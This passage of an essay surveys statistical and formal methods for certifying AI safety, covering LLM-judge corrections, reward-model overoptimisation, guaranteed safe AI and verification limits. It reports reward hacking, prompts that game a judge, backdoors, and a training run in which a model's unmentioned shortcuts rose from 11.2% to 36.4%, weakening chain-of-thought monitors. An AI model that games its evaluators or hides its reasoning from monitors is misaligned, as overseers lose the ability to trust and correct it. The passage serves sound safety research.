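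The margin depends on how often the judge and the panel disagree. In the example they disagree on 47 replies (29 false alarms and 18 misses), which gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 2.5%. The panel's marks alone would give 1.5% to 2.5%, so the judge adds very little precision. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's marks by a weight estimated from the data, close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for an accurate one. With the best weight, about 0.58 here, the 3,000 human marks give the same precision as about 5,000 would without the judge. If the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, they would give the same precision as about 30,000.

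The interval needs four assumptions.

- The panel's replies are a random sample of the replies that the estimate covers, from the same model. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two populations differ. The 1978 correction tolerates a change in how common harm is, as long as s and c stay fixed.
- The panel's marks are right, or at least define what the company means by harm.
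- Nobody tuned the judge on the panel's sample.
- The sample is large enough for a normal approximation.

The last assumption is a problem for rare harms. If the judge and the panel agreed on all 3,000 replies, the formula would give a margin of zero. But by the rule of three, the judge could still be missing harm in 0.1% of replies, or 2,000 in the month. Running the judge on two million replies doesn't tighten the bound on a kind of harm that it always misses, because only the panel can find that harm.

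The method does well when its assumptions hold. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes about 3.7 million simulated trials of nine standard tests, with several judge biases acting at once. With the correction, the tests gave false positives at about the intended rate, while tests on raw judge scores gave too many. The paper's software reports no result from a judge with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is very low for safety work, because if 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a random sample of 15 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

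Fiedler also found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods compared. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. When judges are this poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

### When the judge and the certificate depend on each other

A certificate can also fail because the judge's scores are not independent. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* puts a broad family of alignment methods with probabilistic guarantees into one proof framework and finds that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependence into data that the proof assumes are independent. A system can then appear certified while it violates its safety constraint. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* finds a similar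 problem in training from AI feedback, where a model's judgments replace people's.

The scores are dependent partly because a single judge produces them all. Suppose a developer trains a judge on a limited set of human labels, and retraining it on a different set of the same size would typically change the share of a given model's replies it flags by one percentage point. The developer then scores 4,000 test replies and finds about 2% harmful. The usual formula treats the 4,000 scores as independent and gives a standard error of 0.22 points. But chance variation in the training labels shifts all 4,000 scores together, and testing more replies doesn't reduce that shift. A "95% upper bound" computed from this standard error would be false about 36% of the time.

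In HC-RLHF, the same cost model helps train the candidate model and then scores it in the safety test. The candidate may therefore have learned to give the kinds of reply that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, even though the test prompts are held out from training.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* also derives sufficient conditions for recovering a valid certificate. For a test like HC-RLHF's, the proof in the previous section indicates that it is enough for the developer to fix both the candidate and the judge before drawing the test prompts. The scores are then i.i.d. given the candidate and judge, so the bound on the candidate's average score is valid. To bound harm rather than the score, the developer can have people mark the candidate's replies to a random sample of the test prompts, and replace the t-test with an upper bound from prediction-powered inference.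 This requires new human marks for every candidate, including those that fail.

Adding a second judge is cheaper, but Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure probabilities also applies here. If two judges each miss 30% of harmful replies, both will miss 9% if their misses are independent, but they may both miss as many as 30% if they learned the same blind spots from the same data. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies systems built from several agents, warns that a bound that wrongly assumes independence looks as reassuring as a valid one, and that nothing in the process reveals the mistake. It limits its certificates to one distribution of tasks, one arrangement of agents and one set of model versions, so a certificate no longer applies once the developer upgrades a model.

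### Why an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on replies from the model they are about to train. Training then makes the replies that the reward model overrates more common. This is distribution shift again, but here the developer's own procedure causes it.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that shows how much this can matter. Let π be the base model's distribution over replies, h the true reward and r the learned one. They assume that training on a reward f multiplies the probability of each reply x by exp(βf(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the strength of the training. This is the exact solution if the aim is to maximise

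average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model‖π),

the usual objective in RLHF. The regret is how much worse the model trained on r does on this objective, scored with the true reward, than the model trained on h. For any distribution ρ that gives some probability to every reply the base model can produce,

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

- Var_ρ(h − r) is the variance of the reward model's error on replies drawn from ρ, such as those used to check it. An error that is the same for every reply doesn't count, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.
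- C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio between a reply's probability after training and its probability under ρ. The maximum runs over all replies and over every reward on the straight line from r to h.

The proof has three steps. First, the regret equals 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model trained on r from the model trained on h. Second, that divergence is at most β²/2 times the largest variance of h − r under any model on the path between those two models. Third, if no reply is more than C times as probable under any model on that path as under ρ, the variance of h − r under each of these models is at most C times its variance under ρ.

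An example in their paper, with numbers chosen here for illustration, shows the danger. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the base model's replies are good, with a true reward of 0, and one is bad, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the good replies correctly but gives the bad one +1. On the base model's replies, it is right 99.9% of the time and its error has a variance of only 0.004.

| Training strength β | Bad replies after training | Coverage factor | Regret | Upper bound on regret |
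| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 13% | 129 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 957 | 1.6 | 19 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its error is harmless with light training, but with strong training nearly every reply is bad, and the reward model still gives the replies an excellent average score of 0.96. The strongly trained model would therefore pass a safety test that used the same reward model. Prediction-powered inference would not help if the human marks came from the base model's replies, where the average error is only 0.002. The corrected estimate would be about 0.95, while the true average is −0.96. Human marks on a handful of the strongly trained model's own replies would be enough to reveal the problem.

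Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask which replies experts should label before training. Suppose bad replies come in 1,000 distinct forms and each label corrects the reward model only for the form it covers. At β = 10, even if experts labelled 1.8 million of the base model's replies, there is a 95% probability that the trained model would still give bad replies at least 21% of the time. Their alternative, envelope sampling, takes replies from a model trained on the flawed reward and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. Labelling about 20,000 of these replies would find all the errors with 95% probability. The difference is probably smaller in practice because real reward models generalise from their labels, but envelope sampling also reduced reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy. The method assumes that the true reward lies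 within a set distance of the current judge's score, which they concede nobody can usually verify.

These errors can also cause harm when the model's weights stay fixed. If the developer leaves the base model alone, samples 1,000 replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score, the user gets a bad reply 63% of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret of this method by a quantity that grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error. Prompts can also exploit a judge. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary taken from the judge's preferred wording, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

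Developers often try to limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the base model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the base model, and then fell. Stopping early can therefore help, but a developer without a gold reward has to find the turning point some other way. A limit on the divergence is also a weak guarantee against rare failures, because even a limit of one nat allows a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to about 22%.

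Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the tail of the reward model's error matters as well. If large errors are rare enough (a light tail), loosening the limit on divergence can bring arbitrarily large true gains. With a heavy tail, some models get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, though they expect that later sources of reward may not be. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information. The paper also proves that a much simpler proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which fits the first row of the table.

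### Training that reduced the evidence

Training can also make a method that developers use to detect bad behaviour less reliable. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which often reveals when the model has taken a shortcut to a high score. When Google released its model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it estimated the effect of training on this reasoning by analysing an existing run in which the training process had access to the reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

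During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the run by the terms alone would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

A monitor that relies on open mentions had a sensitivity, in the sense used for judges, of at most 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. A developer who corrected the final count with the initial sensitivity would underestimate the number of shortcuts by 28%. The 61% figure overstates how much the model hid because it counts words, not shortcuts. If shortcuts increased by 26%, the number that the model openly mentioned fell by only about 10%.

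This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger runs. The direction of the effects is better supported, because in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use the monitors' findings to repair training environments that reward shortcuts. Mowshowitz thinks such indirect uses have not yet degraded monitoring much, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. Keeping a monitor out of training removes one cause of falling sensitivity, but a developer still has to remeasure sensitivity for each new model. That requires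 finding shortcuts without relying on the model's own account, such as by having people inspect a random sample of its solutions.

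## Can an explicit model of the world give stronger guarantees?

A random sample of what a system has already done cannot include situations that have yet to arise. To cover those situations, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers write down a model of how an AI system affects the world, then prove that the system is safe in every situation the model allows.

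Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can also plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, and testers cannot feasibly find it unless they know the trigger. They also point to systems that recognise tests and to distribution shift, which they think engineers should assume will occur, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Distribution shift is a strong reason not to rely only on tests before release, but a weaker objection to continued random audits, which reach new situations once they occur. That is still too late if a single error is catastrophic.

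Some researchers propose modeling the world rather than the inside of the AI system, because the world may be simpler. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that only experience can show whether the world is simpler to model in a given domain.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI. Wing co-wrote the paper, and the components resemble the parts of her formula D, M ⊨ P, except that a model of the world replaces the assumptions about data.

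| Component | What it does | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Predicts what follows from each of the AI system's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language that another AI system interprets | Formal definitions whose parts people have all checked |
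| Verifier | Establishes how well the system meets the specification within the model | A standard set of tests | A proof that the probability of a violation is zero or below a stated limit |

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at up to 1.5 metres a second, brakes as soon as anyone comes within 3 metres, and takes half a second to stop. The specification is that it never touches a person while it is moving. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. During the half second of braking, the robot covers at most 0.75 metres and the person at most 1 metre, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.75 metres and the robot always stops in time. This proof covers every possible path through the warehouse without sampling.

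But someone who runs at 7 metres a second covers 3.5 metres before the robot has stopped. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model does. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the model is wrong in the next encounter with probability at most ε. The model then holds throughout n encounters with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a runner, the proof guarantees safety over 1,000 encounters with a probability of only about 90%. The true figure is probably higher, because most runners will not head for the robot, but the proof does not cover them.

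To raise the guarantee to 99.9%, the engineers need an error rate of about one in a million. By the rule of three, it takes about three million observed encounters without a runner to show this. The engineers therefore still need statistical evidence, but about how people move instead of how the robot performs. This helps because they can observe people in warehouses before any robot is there, and can reuse the observations for every later version of the robot. The observations become less useful if people start to move differently around robots. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar worry about drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

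Doubts about the model as a whole also weaken the guarantee. If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million within the model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the overall bound is just over 1%, and a better proof cannot bring it below 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a simple backup system when it finds them.

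### Taking the cautious hypothesis

Engineers rarely have a single model that they fully trust. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to bound the probability of harm when several theories of the world are plausible. Suppose three theories disagree about an action that an AI agent is considering:

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
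| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 29% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.3%, but that is far too low if C is true. A safe bound has to come from a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

When observations are i.i.d., the rule is to multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then take the bound from the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is C, with 0.6% against 0.58% for B, so the bound is 60%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true chance of harm never exceeds a bound chosen this way. By then, the true theory is the most probable one. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no higher, so its chance of harm must be at least as high. However, the theorem does not give the number of observations required, so a user cannot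 tell whether the bound holds yet.

An agent's observations are usually not i.i.d., because what the agent sees depends on what it has done. One method can still bound the chance of harm at a chosen confidence level. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step and for every action.

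The proof works like the sceptic's bet against the chatbot company. It uses one divided by the current probability of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, this number is never expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps more than δ times its prior probability. This is above α, so the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest chance of harm in the set is at least the true chance.

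If the true theory had a prior probability of at least 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.5%. Theory C then stays in the set, and the bound is 60%. If later observations reduce C's probability to 0.4%, a rule with α = 0.49% drops C, and the bound falls to 2%.

Both results again assume correct specification, meaning that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the i.i.d. argument still applies to the closest candidates, but the chance of harm under those candidates can be lower than the real one.

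The second result also requires the user to know a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability, a severe demand when the set of theories is rich. If priors follow description length and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is 2^(−1000), and α must be smaller still. The set will then probably include theories that match everything observed so far but predict that the next action will cause disaster, so the agent may do nothing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list both overcaution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities as open problems.

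They tried the approach on a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and dies if its reward exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories of how rewards work, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. With very small values of α, the agent rarely died but could do almost nothing. With α close to 1, it died often. With values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging over the theories. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test the assumption most likely to fail in practice. It also showed that limiting the risk of each action does not keep the risk over a whole game below the same limit. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% chance of death each will die in 93% of games.

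The cautious rule could help when recorded harm is used as a proxy for actual harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so with a small enough α both will very probably stay in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the rule can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with them.

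### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Nobody can compute exact probabilities for a rich set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and that network might learn to understate harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that training produces a network that does this.

Their predictor learns from a fixed set of records that separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but a website's text enters the records only as "this site stated the following". The predictor should then learn to estimate whether a statement is true, not just whether people would say it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so they call it disinterested. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the odds of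 harm too much.

The standard of comparison is Pₙ, the exact Bayesian posterior given the n training records. A predictor is dangerous if, according to Pₙ, using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. With a limit of 1, for example, a harm that would otherwise have a probability of 0.1% could rise to about 0.27%. The theorem is

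P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

- R describes predictors before training, when their parameters are random. Group them into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band.

The proof is that, after training, the dangerous share in every band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. As with HC-RLHF, the probability is over runs of the training procedure, so the bound does not certify a particular predictor.

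Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, and the guardrail has to miss the danger on every turn. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20000). They point out that the theorem does not assume independence, but without it the figure means little, because a single flaw, such as underrating every psychological harm, could cause all the errors. They expect errors that broad to increase the training loss and so put the predictor in a different band. That would not tighten the bound as stated, because R is the largest share in any band, including those with a high loss.

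The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. This makes a large C less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the theorem has to assume a limit on C. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute C or R in practice, and that a search for dangerous predictors can show that R is too large but not that it is small enough.

The guarantee is also relative to Pₙ, not to the real world. If the records contain no sign of some hazard, Pₙ may give it a very low probability, and a predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly can then cause harm and still count as safe. Even with a perfect match, many answers that each add an acceptable risk can add up to an unacceptable one, so a separate assumption has to rule this out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries,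 agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. Their theorem is best read as describing what someone would have to show about training, much like the safety case based on debate.

### What no verifier can do

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment concerns every possible input. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

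Part of the argument is about computation. Checking whether a property holds on all inputs is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always gives the right answer. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, meaning no method answers it correctly in every case. Agarwal notes that current language models do not strictly belong in that class, because their memory and numerical precision are finite.

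The other part is about evidence. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and counts as aligned if it answers yes to at least 95% of those numbers. A system that answers yes only above 0.04 is aligned, but one that answers yes only above 0.06 is not. A verifier that tries only inputs outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot tell them apart, and any finite list of inputs will fail to distinguish some such pair.

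This second argument applies only to verifiers that query a system from the outside. A verifier that reads the system's parameters would find the 0.04 or 0.06 directly. The three-way conflict still holds, because NP-hardness alone rules out a fast verifier that is both sound and complete. A verifier that accepts a small chance of error can also tell these two versions apart by querying them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 random inputs are enough for 95% confidence.

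Agarwal describes what remains possible when a verifier gives up one property:

| Property given up | What remains | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractability | Exact answers for networks of moderate size | The time needed can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Fast proofs for a limited region of inputs | Inputs outside the region have no guarantee |
| Soundness | Statistical guarantees with a small chance of a false certificate | Real inputs may differ from test inputs, and tests often measure a proxy |

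Guaranteed safe AI can do without completeness. If the verifier rejects a safe system, engineers can redesign the system until a proof succeeds. The hardness result concerns the worst cases among all networks, so it does not show that a network designed for verification is hard to verify. But an incomplete method can leave a lot unproved, even for a small network. Agarwal trained a network with only 32 hidden units and used a fast, sound method to check a property over a region of inputs. The method proved the property on boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more.

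*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the conflict to systems with finitely many states, but again only for the worst specifications. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion. These results make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely, but some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

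Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that holds even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x encode an input, the system's output and the policy that the output must obey. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound system of proof and any large enough n, there is no proof of a statement of the form

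"x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is above n".

Suppose there were such a proof. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find the first one of this form and print its x. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus enough to write down n, which is far fewer than n bits when n is large. So x would have complexity below n, which contradicts the proof.

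Hasan's argument does not support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The unprovable part is that a case has high complexity, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Compliance alone can be easy to prove. For example, a log of a million random robot speeds has very high complexity, but anyone can check line by line that none is above 1.5 metres a second. Hasan's own recommendation that each output come with a proof of compliance depends on such proofs being available.

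### Harm, people and scale

The practical objections to guaranteed safe AI are more serious than these theorems. One is that the specification would need a formula for harmful advice, and nobody has one. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A proxy for harm can fail when a system is optimised against it, as happens with reward models.

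Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are much narrower, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that a car must not hit anything, even if nobody can define what its camera should recognise as a pedestrian. They also suggest using several specifications at once and letting AI systems find cases where two candidates disagree. They argue, too, that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do. That is less convincing, since the panel in the November audit could recognise a harmful reply without a formal definition of harm. But a panel can judge only the replies it sees, and a proof about unseen replies does need such a definition.

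People are also hard to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would be roughly as complex as a general AI system, and probably no easier to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model allow a range of behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier must then prove safety for everything in that range. In the warehouse example, people could walk anywhere at up to 2 metres a second.

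This approach works well for movement, and the engineers could allow for runners too by fitting sensors that reach beyond 4.25 metres. But if the model allows a chatbot's users to do anything at all after reading a reply, the verifier cannot prove that any reply is safe, so the approach works badly for conversation. Someone would have to justify any limit the model places on what users might do.

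Critics also doubt that anyone could build an accurate enough model of something as complicated as an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This last reply shows at most that accurate models can exist, because the model that makes an AI system dangerous could be encoded in its parameters in a form that no engineer can audit.

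The remaining objection is the amount of work, since proving even simple properties of software has required scarce specialists. The proponents have a good answer, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so an AI system can search for the proof without having to be trusted. People still have to read the specification and the world model themselves.

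### What was feasible in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes guaranteed safety by design. But it concludes that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Bengio and Dalrymple both contributed to the document, so this conclusion did not come only from sceptics. The document also notes that guarantees can be limited to some modules of a system, which is a much easier goal.

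The largest practical effort described in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that verifies an AI's outputs before releasing them.

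In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine learning strand and moved its £18 million to verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs while people review the specifications and assumptions.

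In a US military research programme on cybersecurity, formally verified software, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. Software suits this approach because the world model it needs consists mostly of the rules of a programming language and the behaviour of a processor, which engineers understand far better than they understand people. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

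ARIA's new plan therefore offers guarantees mainly about what AI agents produce, such as code, rather than about the agents themselves. Ammann expects proof checking to reduce how much people have to trust the agents. One open question Ammann lists is how much the agents can help if alignment methods stop working on more capable models.
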